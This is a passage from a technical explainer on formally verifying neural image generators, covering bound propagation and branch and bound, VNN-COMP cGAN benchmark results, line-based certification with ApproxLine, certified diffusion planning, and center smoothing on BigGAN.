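The two-number generator used earlier to explain seeds can serve as a miniature of this benchmark if its outputs become pixels, which cannot be negative. A ReLU unit enforces that by replacing negative numbers with zero:

p₁ = ReLU(c + z), p₂ = ReLU(c − z).

Suppose the second network estimates the distance as r = (p₁ + p₂)/2. When c + z and c − z are both nonnegative, the noise cancels and r equals c. Suppose also that c ranges from 1 to 2 and z from −2 to 2, and that r must stay between 0.8 and 2.2.

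The simplest form of bound propagation passes an interval through each step. Both c + z and c − z lie between −1 and 4, so after the ReLU units each pixel lies between 0 and 4, and so does r. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. The intervals don't record that both pixels depend on the same noise, so they allow a picture with both pixels at 4, which would require the noise to be 2 and −2 at the same time.

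Linear bound propagation keeps that connection by enclosing each ReLU unit between two straight lines. For an input a between −1 and 4,

a ≤ ReLU(a) ≤ 0.8(a + 1).

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU curve, at (−1, 0) and (4, 4). Putting these lines into the formula for r gives

c ≤ r ≤ 0.8c + 0.8.

The noise cancels in both bounds. Since c is between 1 and 2, r must be between 1 and 2.4. That proves the lower limit of 0.8 but not the upper limit of 2.2.

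α,β-CROWN, the overall winner in 2023, 2025 and 2026, builds on this method. The lower line may have any slope from 0 to 1, and the program adjusts such choices by gradient ascent to tighten the final bounds. PyRAT and CORA use zonotopes, which are sets that also preserve linear relations between quantities.

### Branch and bound

If the bounds are too loose, a verifier can use branch and bound, which divides the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. In the example, a natural first division is by whether c + z is negative.

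If c + z is negative, p₁ is 0 and r is half of p₂, so r is at most 2. If c + z is not negative, p₁ equals c + z exactly, but p₂ still has its loose upper line and the bound on r remains 2.4. This is above 2.2, so the verifier splits this case again by the sign of c − z. If c − z is negative, p₂ is 0 and r is at most 2. Otherwise both pixel values are exact and r equals c, which is at most 2. All three cases stay below 2.2, so the property holds for every permitted request and noise value.

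If the upper limit had been 1.9, no amount of division would have produced a proof, because c = 2 and z = 0 give r = 2, which exceeds the limit. Most verifiers look for a counterexample like this before attempting a proof. In 2026, α,β-CROWN found most of its counterexamples on the cGAN benchmark in under a second, while its proofs took at least six seconds each.

Each division can double the number of cases. Thirty ReLU units with uncertain signs could require about a billion cases, although many usually finish early. A verifier can instead divide the input box, which suits the cGAN benchmark because it has only five inputs. Halving the range of each input gives 32 smaller boxes. A classifier for 32 by 32 colour photographs has 3,072 inputs, and halving all of their ranges would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

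### Why the two networks form a chain

The benchmark joins the generator and the discriminator into one network with five inputs, so the picture becomes an intermediate layer, and the property concerns only the network's distance output. A verifier could instead compute a range for each of the generator's thousands of output pixels, but nobody can write down which pixel values amount to "a vehicle 20 metres away", so there would be nothing to check those ranges against. In the combined network, the verifier checks whether a single number stays in a range, a kind of problem that verifiers already handle.

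Analysing the chain as a whole also gives tighter bounds than analysing the two networks one after the other. In the two-pixel example, passing only the pixel ranges to the second network gives a maximum of 4 for r. Tracing the linear bounds back through the picture to c and z lowers that maximum to 2.4 before any branching.

### Results from 2023 to 2026

The table shows, for selected tools, how many instances each proved true and how many it refuted with a counterexample. The 2025 results come from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). A dash means that the results for that year do not list the tool.

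| Tool | 2023: proved + refuted | 2025: proved + refuted | 2026: proved + refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 8 + 13 | 9 + 12 | 8 + 12 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 8 + 12 |
| PyRAT | 8 + 11 | 9 + 12 | 8 + 11 |
| NeuralSAT | 3 + 11 | 9 + 12 | 4 + 12 |
| nnenum | 6 + 11 | 7 + 10 | 0 + 1 |
| NNV | 3 + 11 | 5 + 11 | 0 + 11 |
| Marabou | 0 + 13 | – | – |
| SobolBox (by sampling) | – | 9 + 10 | 9 + 10, and 2 wrong |

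α,β-CROWN settled 21 instances in 2023, more than any other tool. In 2025 three tools settled all 21, and in 2026 the two leaders settled 20 each. One of them, Vibecheck, is a verifier that its developers at Stony Brook wrote in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

These figures do not measure progress from year to year, because the instances changed. There were 8 true and 13 false instances in 2023, but 9 true and 12 false in 2025. The sharp falls for nnenum and NNV in 2026 may therefore come from the new instances as much as from changes to the tools.

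More than half of the properties were false each time. This share depends on how much wider the designers made the output range than the input range, so it is not a failure rate for image generators. But the results show that a generator trained to draw a vehicle at a requested distance can miss a narrow target range for some inputs in a small box.

SobolBox never proves anything. It samples points spread evenly through the input box, searches outwards from those with the most extreme results, and reports that the property holds if the output range it has found contains no violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". The competition accepts an answer of "holds" unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, so in 2026 SobolBox got credit for nine such answers, one more than the best proof-based tool. It also gave two wrong answers, probably because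 its search missed counterexamples that other tools found. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, which left SobolBox with −110 points on this benchmark.

### What a proof covers

A proved instance establishes a conformity property, so two pictures from the input box may still show different roads, weather or vehicles. The guarantee covers the discriminator's distance estimate, so if that estimate is wrong for certain pictures, a proof can hold for a vehicle that looks much too close. This could happen because the two networks were trained together, and the generator could have picked up patterns that produce an estimate of 20 metres where a person would see a different distance. Counterexamples are ambiguous too, since either the generator drew the vehicle in the wrong place or the discriminator gave a wrong estimate for a good picture. The property also leaves out the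 discriminator's realism score, so a proof does not rule out a picture that looks nothing like a road.

The proof has to cover the worst case, so one bad noise vector in the box makes the property false, even if the generator would almost never draw it at random. A proof for a small box also doesn't cover the scenes that noise outside the box would produce. A probabilistic analysis would instead determine the probability that randomly drawn noise gives an acceptable image.

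Two other benchmarks in the competition also chain a generator to a second network. They take the generator as an accurate model of the world and test the second network, whereas the cGAN benchmark relies on the second network to test the generator. In one of the two, a generator produces sheared versions of a handwritten digit, and a classifier has to label all of them correctly. In the other, a cGAN draws what an aircraft's camera would see on a taxiway, and the proof concerns the network that steers the aircraft. In 2026, six tools settled all 72 sheared-digit instances and nine settled all 60 aircraft instances, although SobolBox was one of the nine.

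Verifiers can be wrong. In 2023 Marabou reported verifying all 200 instances of a benchmark on vision transformers. The α,β-CROWN team later discovered that these results were unsound, and Brix and colleagues attribute the fault to Gurobi, an outside optimisation program that Marabou used. Ladner and colleagues list as a long-term goal that tools produce proofs of their "holds" answers, so that other programs can check them.

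Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but a computer running the network rounds its results, so an output very close to the limit can fall on either side of it. In 2026 the organisers checked counterexamples in one fixed software environment and required the inputs to lie exactly within the permitted box. If an output fell short of violating the limit by no more than 0.0001, the tool kept its points, but its counterexample could not overturn another tool's proof.

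### Comparing two generated pictures

If an output-similarity property lets both inputs vary, an engineer cannot compute either image in advance, so the verifier has to analyse pairs of inputs. The usual method is to build a larger network that contains two copies of the generator and subtracts one output from the other.

In the two-pixel example, suppose the noise stays fixed while c changes by at most 0.1, and both requests remain between 1 and 2. The first pixel can then change by at most 0.1, because a ReLU unit never increases the distance between two numbers. Bounding the two copies separately does not reveal this. Each pixel value lies between 0 and 4, so the bound on their difference is 4. Linear bounds on the joint network do better, since they can use the fact that the two requests are close. With the lines given earlier, the difference is at most

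0.8(c' + z + 1) − (c + z) = 0.8 − 0.2(c + z) + 0.8(c' − c) ≤ 1.08.

This bound is still more than ten times too large because the two copies of the ReLU unit have separate enclosing lines. Branching on both copies gives four sign combinations, and the change is at most 0.1 in each. For a network with n uncertain ReLU units, the maximum number of combinations rises from 2ⁿ to 4ⁿ.

Comparing two cGAN pictures generated from independent noise would require ten inputs instead of five, as well as a measure of the distance between the pictures. Using LPIPS as that measure would mean adding two copies of a vision network, one for each picture.

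Until 2026, VNN-LIB, the competition's standard format for properties, could not express a statement about several networks or several uses of one network. Benchmark designers had to build such relations into the network file. For example, the aircraft benchmark compares the steering network's output with a linear formula in its inputs. The old format could not relate the two directly, so the designers added a connection that copies the inputs to the output layer.

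VNN-LIB 2.0, released in May 2026, lets one specification declare several networks and relate their inputs and outputs. It also has a formal grammar, so that different tools read the same file in the same way. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the main track was available in the new format, and that some in the extended track were available only in it.

Two of the new-format benchmarks use variants of ACAS Xu, a set of networks with five inputs and 300 neurons that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. One benchmark tests monotonicity, the requirement that a larger input never give a smaller output, which involves comparing two runs of a network. Four tools refuted all 50 of its instances. The other, judging by its name, tests whether networks behave identically. α,β-CROWN settled all 50 of its instances, proving 46 and finding counterexamples to 4, while PyRAT settled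 40, Vibecheck 38 and CORA 32.

The new format makes it easier to state properties that involve two copies of a network, but the verifier still has to analyse both copies. The cGAN benchmark comes in both the old and new formats, and its property still concerns the distance estimate for a single picture.

### NNV3 and generative models

NNV, one of the tools in the results table, represents sets of values as star sets. A star set is a centre plus a weighted sum of directions, with linear limits on the weights. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) extends star sets to videos, graphs and uncertain network weights, but none of its experiments verifies a generative model. The video experiment uses a classifier that labels four-frame clips of handwritten digits. For 7 of 10 clips, NNV3 proved that the label would not change when each pixel could change by up to 3 of 255 brightness levels.

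NNV3 does not yet support autoregressive models, which produce their output one piece at a time, or attention, the central mechanism in transformers. Work on transformers has begun, and Tumlin and colleagues also plan to add autoencoders.

Its probabilistic mode could apply to generators sooner, because it only needs to run the network and does not depend on the architecture. It runs the network on random inputs and constructs a set that should contain almost all outputs. In a test on an object detector, 9,230 calibration samples per property gave at least 99.9 percent confidence, over the choice of samples, that a new random input has at least a 99.9 percent chance of producing an output inside the set.

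## Proving properties along a path between two generated images

The competition's cGAN benchmark restricts its noise values to a small box. Most generators instead draw their latent vectors from a normal distribution, which is unbounded. A value that nearly always lies between −3 and 3 could be 50, and the model may then output garbage. *Verification of deep probabilistic models* (Dvijotham, Garnelo and colleagues, 2018) argues that guarantees covering every random draw are therefore likely to be vacuous. One of its motivating examples is a translation model, which should give equivalent outputs after innocuous changes to its input.

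### A guarantee for most random draws

Their definition treats the input and the latent vector differently. Write x for the input the user controls, z for the latent vector and f for the model. The model has the property if

P(cᵀf(x, z) + d ≥ 0) ≤ ε for every x in a set X,

where c is a list of weights, d is a constant and z comes from a normal distribution. In words, a weighted sum of the outputs must stay below a limit for at least a share 1 − ε of random draws, whichever input the user picks from X.

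This form can express output similarity for a model with one output number. An engineer feeds in two inputs x and x' with the same z and requires f(x', z) − f(x, z) to stay below δ, then repeats the check with the inputs swapped. This corresponds to the same-seed comparison in the two-number example. Dvijotham and colleagues use the same method to state that a larger input should not give a smaller output. However, no weighted sum of output numbers can express that two sentences mean the same thing. To cover translation, an engineer would have to append a scoring model to the network and apply the limit to its score.

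The proof starts by choosing a box for z and counting every draw outside it as a violation. Inside the box, a technique called Lagrangian duality replaces the network with a simple upper limit,

cᵀf(x, z) + d ≤ g + νᵀz for every x in X,

where g is a number and ν is a list of weights. Since z is normal, νᵀz is also normal, with standard deviation ‖ν‖, and a standard formula gives the probability that the right-hand side reaches 0. Adding the probability that z falls outside the box gives a bound on all violations.

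Suppose z has ten components, the box runs from −4 to 4 in each, g is −3 and ‖ν‖ is 1. A normal variable exceeds 3 with probability 0.00135, and at least one of the ten components leaves the box with probability 0.00063. The property therefore fails for at most 0.2 percent of draws. A wider box would reduce the second probability but usually loosen g. Dvijotham and colleagues use gradient descent to find a good compromise, and the bound is valid at every step.

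The argument proves slightly more than the definition requires. The upper limit holds for all inputs in X at once, so if a draw of z keeps that limit below 0, no input in X produces a violation, even if someone fixes z first and then searches through the inputs.

Despite the much more ambitious motivation, the experiments tested a neural process, a network that predicts a whole curve from a few of its points, and included no translation model or image generator. The network had three hidden layers of 64 units and was trained on cumulative distribution functions, which never fall and stay between 0 and 1. For input intervals of width 0.02, Dvijotham and colleagues computed an upper and a lower limit on the prediction, each of which holds with probability at least 99 percent. Both limits rose from left to right, as expected, but this does not prove that every predicted curve rises, because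 a curve can dip while staying between them.

### Following a line through a network

Two years later, *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* applied probabilistic bounds to pictures of faces. Its verifier, ApproxLine, starts with two photographs, which an encoder turns into latent vectors e₁ and e₂. The input neighbourhood is the straight line between these vectors, and a decoder turns each point on the line into a picture. If the photographs show a turned head and its mirror image, the pictures in between show the head at intermediate angles.

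A second network, the attribute detector, then classifies each picture as having or lacking an attribute such as baldness. Attribute consistency is the share of the line on which the detector's output is the same as at e₁. If the share is provably 1, the output never changes along the line. A proved share below 1, such as 0.95, is still informative.

ApproxLine follows the line through both networks layer by layer. A linear layer keeps the line straight, but a ReLU unit bends it where the unit's input crosses zero. ApproxLine cuts the line there and continues with two straight pieces. Each piece has a weight equal to its share of the original line, which is the probability that a uniformly random point on the original line falls in that piece.

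The two-pixel generator from the previous section, p₁ = ReLU(c + z) and p₂ = ReLU(c − z), shows how this works for two neurons. Keep the request c at 1 and move the noise z from −2 to 2. Before the ReLU units, the two values run straight from (−1, 3) to (3, −1). The units cut this line at z = −1 and z = 1, which leaves three pieces:

- (0, 3) to (0, 2), with weight 0.25
- (0, 2) to (2, 0), with weight 0.5
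- (2, 0) to (3, 0), with weight 0.25

Suppose the estimated distance, r = (p₁ + p₂)/2, must be at most 1.2. It equals 1 on the long middle piece. On each short piece it varies between 1 and 1.5, and 40 percent of the piece meets the limit. The exact share of the path that meets the limit is 0.5 + 2 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7.

An earlier method, ExactLine, tracks every piece in this way, which can take too much memory in a large network. Each unit can cut a piece once, so a layer of 1,000 units can turn one piece into 1,001, and the next layer can cut all of those again. ApproxLine saves memory by replacing some pieces with boxes, which store only a range for each neuron. A box keeps the total weight of its pieces but not where that weight lies within the box. Its weight counts towards the lower bound only if every point in the box has the property, and towards the upper bound if any point does.

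| Replaced by a box | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| The last short piece | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| The long middle piece | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| All three pieces together | 0 | 1 |

Every picture on the middle piece meets the limit, but the piece's box also contains (2, 2), where r is 2, so the lower bound doesn't include the piece's weight. ApproxLine therefore merges runs of short neighbouring pieces and keeps the long ones exact. It does this before each convolutional layer if the chain has more than 1,000 points. If the graphics card still runs out of memory, ApproxLine restarts with coarser settings.

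### Why convex methods fail on a long path

Linear bounds and zonotopes enclose the possible values at each layer in a convex set, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. In the example, the path begins at the picture (0, 3) and ends at (3, 0), so every convex set that contains the path also contains the average of these two pictures, (1.5, 1.5).

No picture on the path looks like that average, since the darker of the two pixels never exceeds 1. The statement "the darker pixel is at most 1.2" is therefore true, but a method that puts the whole path into one convex set cannot prove it. Similarly, the average of a face turned left and a face turned right looks like a double exposure. The verifier would have to prove that the detector handles this picture correctly too, although the decoder might never produce it.

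Branch and bound can avoid the problem by first cutting the path into short stretches. The two ends of each stretch then look alike, and their average looks like them too. However, the verifier has to analyze every stretch separately.

### Results on faces and digits

The main experiment used 64-by-64-pixel images from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs labeled for 40 attributes. The decoder had 74,128 neurons and the attribute detector had 24,676. For 100 pairs of photographs with matching attributes, ApproxLine gave lower and upper bounds less than 0.002 apart on average, in under 30 seconds on a graphics card with 12 GB of memory. Exact tracking often ran out of memory. A convex method based on a form of zonotope was the fastest but did not prove any properties.

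Random sampling also did badly in this comparison, partly because of the scoring. If the sampler did not narrow its interval to a width of 0.002 within 60 seconds, it was given the worst possible interval, from 0 to 1. The sampler's interval narrows in proportion to the square root of the number of samples, so a run with only a tenth of the samples it needed would already have had an interval about 0.006 wide. ApproxLine's clearer advantage is that its bounds hold with certainty, whereas the sampler's held with 99.99 percent confidence.

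On networks for handwritten digits, exact tracking fit in memory but took more than twice as long as ApproxLine. Two more precise convex methods, Zonotope and DeepZono, still proved nothing. The comparison did not include a convex method with branch and bound, so it does not show how well such a method would do after splitting the line into segments.

Another test compared four autoencoders on one photograph and its mirror image. Turning a head should not change any of the 40 attributes. For each autoencoder, ApproxLine proved that at least 32 of the detector's answers stayed correct along the whole line. The failures came from actual changes in the detector's answers, not from loose bounds. Each calculation took 30 to 50 seconds, and the widest gap between lower and upper bounds was under 0.000003.

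In the last test, the line started at a photograph's latent vector and moved in the direction that adds a moustache. ApproxLine proved that 30 of the 40 attributes were unaffected, including "bald" and "young". The detector's answer for "no beard" stayed the same on between 83.522 and 83.528 percent of the line. These bounds are very tight, but they do not show whether the detector made a mistake or the decoder drew some beard along with the moustache.

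### A coarse comparison on a thin line

Attribute consistency is an output-similarity property with a very coarse distance, which is 0 if the detector's output is the same for two pictures and 1 otherwise. Pictures of two different people can match on all 40 attributes. A detector that outputs "not bald" for every picture would give a consistency of 1 for baldness with any decoder, even one that produces only noise. As with the cGAN benchmark, the bounds test the generator only if the second network is reliable. If neither network is reliable, the bounds show only how well the two agree.

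The neighbourhood is long enough to include visible changes, unlike a ball of imperceptible pixel changes, but it is a one-dimensional line in a latent space that has 32 or 64 dimensions in these experiments. A random latent vector has probability 0 of lying on the line, and the proof does not cover points off the line, however close they are.

Images from the middle of the line may also be unlike the generator's usual output. A random normal vector with 64 components has a length of about 8, nearly always between 6 and 10. The midpoint between two independent vectors of this kind has a length of only about 5.7. The share of the line that keeps the attribute, with all points weighted equally, is therefore not the share of ordinary outputs that keep it.

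Mirman, Hägele and colleagues published the method as GenProve in *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (2021). Verification has since scaled to larger networks, though mostly for classifiers. In the comparison in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), the largest network that any of the older programs completed was an image classifier with about 968,000 neurons, nearly ten times as many as ApproxLine's decoder and detector together. Those programs use convex sets, so they would still have difficulty with a long path between two pictures.

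Probabilistic methods have progressed more slowly. *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (2026) tracks how probability flows through a network by dividing the space of values into a grid. Its examples are mostly low-dimensional, and the number of grid cells grows quickly with dimension. Ten cells along each of 32 latent dimensions would make 10³² cells.

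### Generators that only describe inputs

In much of the related work, as in the competition's sheared-digit and aircraft benchmarks, the generator only supplies inputs for the network under test. Fijalkow and Gupta's *Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) calls a digit classifier globally robust if, for most random latent vectors, every nearby latent vector also gives a correctly classified picture. Serrano, Sylla and Warren's *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems* (2020) uses 16 by 16 pixel pictures from a decoder to check a network that estimates a car's distance from a lane marking. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) does something similar for a driving controller. Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner's *VeriFlow* (2026) uses a generator to confine proofs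 to likely inputs. GenProve's closest successor, Yuan, Wang and Su's *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023), expresses visible changes to a picture as directions in a generator's latent space, and its code works with both GenProve and ExactLine. In all this work, a fault in the generator weakens the guarantee instead of appearing as a counterexample.

Hanspal and Lomuscio, in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications* (2023), explain how a decoder's faults can make a proof misleading. If a decoder cannot draw glasses, a proof over its pictures may suggest that a classifier ignores glasses, when no picture contained any. They also object to the computation needed to analyse a decoder along with the classifier. They instead attach an invertible encoder to the classifier's intermediate layers, so that the proof can skip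 the decoder. This helps with classifiers, but a robustness test for generators has to examine the decoder.

### Diffusion models

Diffusion models are harder to verify than the decoders above. The verifier has to follow the latent vector through every denoising step, and errors in the bounds can build up. The latent vector also has as many components as the output, and many of these models add random noise at each step.

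Giacomarra, Paoletti and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models*, nevertheless verified a small diffusion generator, apparently the only one anyone has formally verified in this way. Instead of pictures, their models generate routes, for example through a maze or across a road junction. The requirement is a formula in temporal logic, such as "always stay on the road and eventually turn left", so this is a conformity property.

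The method first uses gradient search to find a latent vector whose route meets the requirement. It places a small box around that vector, extending 0.01 in each direction, and tries to prove, using linear bound propagation, that every latent vector in the box gives an acceptable route. After each success it extends the box by another 0.005 and tries again. The simpler interval method gave bounds too loose to use. Once several boxes are ready, Giacomarra and colleagues restrict the generator to drawing latent vectors from them, without changing the relative probabilities of those vectors.

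The experiments covered both GANs and diffusion models. In the task with scattered obstacles, every training route met the requirement, but only 11 percent of the routes the GAN generated did. Searching for a good latent vector each time raised this to 96 percent, and drawing from the certified boxes raised it to 100 percent. At the road junction, the rate was 27 percent for the GAN alone, 72 percent with the search and 100 percent with the certified boxes.

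These boxes extend in every latent dimension, so they cover a neighbourhood more fully than ApproxLine's line does. But they can contain very few of the latent vectors that the original generator would sample. For example, a box that extends 0.1 either side of zero in 15 dimensions has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ under a standard normal distribution. The certificate therefore applies to the restricted generator and leaves nearly all of the original's behaviour unexamined.

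To verify the diffusion models, Giacomarra and colleagues had to use six denoising steps, shorten the routes, remove all randomness after the initial noise and relax the requirements. One check still took about 120 minutes, compared with 2 minutes for a GAN. Growing a single box from 0.01 to 0.1 takes 19 checks, or 38 hours at that rate. They could not run the diffusion experiment on their three-dimensional task, a drone flying through a city, although the GAN version worked. The routes they verified had roughly 30 latent components, whereas Stable Diffusion 1.4 starts from 16,384 random numbers to make a 512 by 512 image.

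Other formal work on diffusion models proves different properties. *Denoising growth complexity* (2026) gives a way to certify how many denoising steps are enough to reach a chosen sampling accuracy. An accurate sampler can still produce very different pictures for two similar prompts if the learned distribution changes sharply between them. *Cert-LAS* (2026) certifies that an ownership watermark survives limited changes to a text-to-image model's parameters. It also notes that existing certified watermarking methods for small classifiers do not transfer directly to diffusion models, which learn continuous distributions in many dimensions.

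## Certifying a large image generator by smoothing

The verifiers in the last two sections track a set of inputs through every layer of a network, and the computation required grows quickly with the network's size. Randomized smoothing only has to run the model on many noisy copies of an input. This is slower for a larger network, but the proof stays the same. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed version of the model, so the user has to use that version in place of the original.

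### Randomized smoothing for classifiers

To smooth a classifier at a picture x, a program adds an independent normal random number with standard deviation σ to every pixel, classifies the noisy copy, and repeats this thousands of times. The smoothed classifier returns the most common label.

Let p be the probability that a noisy copy of x gets this label. If someone changes x by a Euclidean distance of at most ε, the probability of the label is still at least

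Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function. Kumar and Goldstein take this bound from a 2019 result by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter. With p = 0.9, σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, the probability can fall to 0.78 at worst. The label is certain to keep its majority up to ε = σΦ⁻¹(p), which is 0.64 here.

The bound holds because the noisy copies of x overlap with those of the changed picture, so no classifier can label the two sets very differently. In the worst case, the boundary between labels is flat and perpendicular to the change. It then lies at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x, and when the picture moves ε closer to it, exactly the share of noisy copies given by the formula stays on the original side. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that, for a given σ, the bound depends only on p and the size of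 the change, whatever the model's architecture.

A program can only estimate p from samples, so it uses a lower confidence limit instead. The certificate therefore holds with a stated confidence rather than with certainty.

### Why images need something other than a vote

Voting works when a classifier assigns only a few different labels to thousands of noisy copies of an input. An image generator almost never produces the same picture twice, so nearly every picture would get only one vote.

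For a model that outputs a single number, an average can replace the vote. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) looks for the largest input change that keeps this average within a set distance of its original value. Averaging works badly for pictures because it can superimpose different images, as with the left-facing and right-facing heads in the last section.

The guarantee for averages can also be very weak. In their appendix, Kumar and Goldstein consider a known limit on how far an average output can move in Euclidean distance. For 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, the limit is 19.04 when ε is twice σ. This excludes little, because an all-black and an all-white image of that size are only 28 apart. Center smoothing gave smaller bounds at every radius tested, but the comparison is uneven because a center smoothing bound holds only near the input tested,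 while the limit for averages holds at every input.

Another approach is to certify each pixel separately, as researchers have done for networks that label every pixel. Kumar and Goldstein object that the uncertainty accumulates across pixels, so the method often leaves some pixels in a large picture undecided.

Center smoothing runs the generator on noisy copies of the input and finds the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs, using whichever distance d the user has chosen. The smoothed generator returns the ball's centre as a single typical output. If an output already outside the ball moves further away, the result stays the same, whereas an average would shift.

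### The proof with two overlapping balls

Let f̄(x) be the centre that the method returns at x. Let R be a radius large enough that the ball of radius R around f̄(x) contains more than half of the noisy outputs at every input x' within ε of x.

Now consider the noisy outputs at one particular x'. More than half of them lie in the ball around f̄(x). At least half lie in the smallest ball at x', which has centre f̄(x') and some radius r'. These shares add up to more than 100 percent, so at least one output y lies in both balls. By the triangle inequality,

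d(f̄(x), f̄(x')) ≤ d(f̄(x), y) + d(y, f̄(x')) ≤ R + r'.

The radius r' is at most R, because r' is the smallest radius that captures half of the outputs at x', and the ball of radius R captures more than half. The two centres are therefore at most 2R apart.

The method finds R without checking every x' by using the bound for classifiers, which applies because each output either lies in the ball or doesn't. If a share p of the outputs at x lies in the ball, the share at x' is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ). This is more than half whenever p is more than Φ(ε/σ). For ε = σ, R must therefore be large enough for the ball to contain just over 84 percent of the outputs at x.

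Suppose 60 percent of the noisy copies of x produce similar pictures of a dog and 40 percent produce similar pictures of a cat. The smoothed generator returns a dog. A change of size σ in x could reduce the share of dogs to 23 percent, and the generator would then return a cat. The method accounts for this because the ball around the dog must contain 84 percent of the pictures, which requires including more than half of the cats. R is therefore at least as large as the distance from the dog to those cats.

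### From the proof to a program

Finding the smallest ball exactly is an NP-complete problem for a general distance, and a program has only samples of the outputs to work with. Kumar and Goldstein's version has four steps:

1. Generate n noisy outputs and choose the one with the smallest median distance to the rest.
2. Generate n new outputs and check that enough of them lie within that median distance of the chosen output. If too few do, return nothing.
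3. To compute a certificate, generate another m outputs and measure their distances from the chosen one.
4. Let R̂ be a high quantile of these distances, and certify a distance of 3R̂.

The factor is 3 instead of 2 because the program returns one of the sampled outputs, which may lie anywhere in the best ball. If that ball has radius r, any two outputs inside it are at most 2r apart, so a ball of radius 2r around any one of them contains all the others. In the proof, this increases the second ball's radius from R̂ to 2R̂ and brings the total to 3R̂.

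A small number Δ allows for sampling error in the first two steps. The program guarantees only that the ball at x' holds a share of at least 1/2 − Δ, so the ball around the original output has to hold more than 1/2 + Δ for the two to overlap. The required share at x becomes

p = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1/2 + Δ) + ε/σ),

and the program raises it slightly to allow for sampling error in the third step:

q = p + √(ln(1/α₂)/2m).

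Here α₂ is the accepted probability that R̂ is too small. The table uses Δ = 0.05, α₂ = 0.005 and m = 10,000.

| Change in input | Required share p | Quantile q | Outputs that may lie further away than R̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = σ | 0.870 | 0.886 | about 1,140 of 10,000 |
| ε = 1.5σ | 0.948 | 0.964 | about 360 |
| ε = 2σ | 0.983 | 0.9995 | about 5 |

Just above 2σ, q exceeds 1 and the program cannot give a certificate. Using a million samples helps a little, lowering q at 2σ to 0.985.

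For a fixed ε, the user can either add more noise or use a stricter quantile q. More noise spreads the outputs out, while with less noise the ball must contain nearly all of them. In Kumar and Goldstein's experiments, less noise gave better certificates as long as q stayed below 1.

### Why LPIPS raises the factor to 10

LPIPS satisfies only the relaxed triangle inequality with γ = 2, so every use of the inequality in the proof costs a factor of 2. Two images in a ball of radius r can be γ(r + r) = 4r apart, so the second ball has a radius of up to 4R̂. Joining the two balls through a shared output then gives

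γ(R̂ + 2γR̂) = γ(1 + 2γ)R̂ = 10R̂.

Using the square root of LPIPS, which satisfies the ordinary triangle inequality, would improve this bound slightly. The square root is at most 3√R̂, so the LPIPS distance is at most 9R̂.

A certified distance of 0.3, the lower of the two earlier estimates for a visible difference, requires R̂ to be at most 0.03. For ε = σ, this means that about 89 percent of the noisy outputs must lie within 0.03 of the returned image, a tenth of the certified distance. If, for illustration, the generator's most different pictures were 0.7 apart, the bound would rule out no picture for any R̂ above 0.07. This could happen even if the noisy outputs all looked alike.

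### The BigGAN experiment

Kumar and Goldstein tested this version on BigGAN, a generative adversarial network trained to generate images of the categories in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. BigGAN turns 128 latent variables into a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels, which has four times as many pixels as the largest images in the cGAN benchmark.

The experiment used 50 random latent vectors and radii from 0.01 to 0.05, with ε equal to σ or 1.5σ. Smoothing and certifying each vector took about three minutes on one graphics card. To save memory and time, the program drew about 30 candidate images and returned the one with the smallest median distance to 2,000 others. This takes 60,000 distance calculations, instead of the roughly two million needed to compare all 2,000 images with one another. The proof omits the chance, less than one in a billion, that all 30 candidates miss the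 best ball.

Kumar and Goldstein give the certified LPIPS distances only as a plotted curve of medians, so it is hard to tell whether they fall below 0.3. They report that the distance grew faster with the input radius than in their other experiments, because of the factor of 10, and that the smoothed images stayed close to BigGAN's own.

The conference paper gives Δ = 0.8 for this experiment, which is an error because the definition limits Δ to at most 1/2. With 0.8, the ball would have to hold 130 percent of the outputs. Kumar and Goldstein left the number unchanged in a later revision. The 0.8 may be a misprint for 0.08. With 2,000 samples, the allowance for sampling error is 0.039, so a Δ of 0.05 would often make the program return nothing, whereas 0.08 would nearly always work. With Δ = 0.08, the quantiles would be about 0.90 and 0.97.

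The neighbourhood is also small. A standard normal vector with 128 components has a length of about 11.3, and two independent ones are about 16 apart. A radius of 0.05 is about 1/320 of that distance. But the ball extends in all 128 dimensions, whereas GenProve follows a line between two latent vectors. Kumar and Goldstein say the radii are small because the latent space has far fewer dimensions than the images they used as inputs elsewhere.

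### Face detection and the effect of many dimensions

Center smoothing gave a much clearer result for a face detector, which outputs a rectangle around a face. Outputs were compared by Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the fraction of the two rectangles' combined area that they share. This distance satisfies the ordinary triangle inequality, so the factor was 3. With ε = 2σ, the certified distance stayed below 0.2 for every radius from 0.1 to 0.5. The rectangle for any altered photograph within the radius would therefore share at least 80 percent of its combined area with the original rectangle.

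That figure comes from a curve of medians over 50 photographs, so at a given radius up to half of the photographs could have a weaker guarantee. The changes are also tiny, at most a third the size of a one-level change to every colour value in a 224 by 224 picture.

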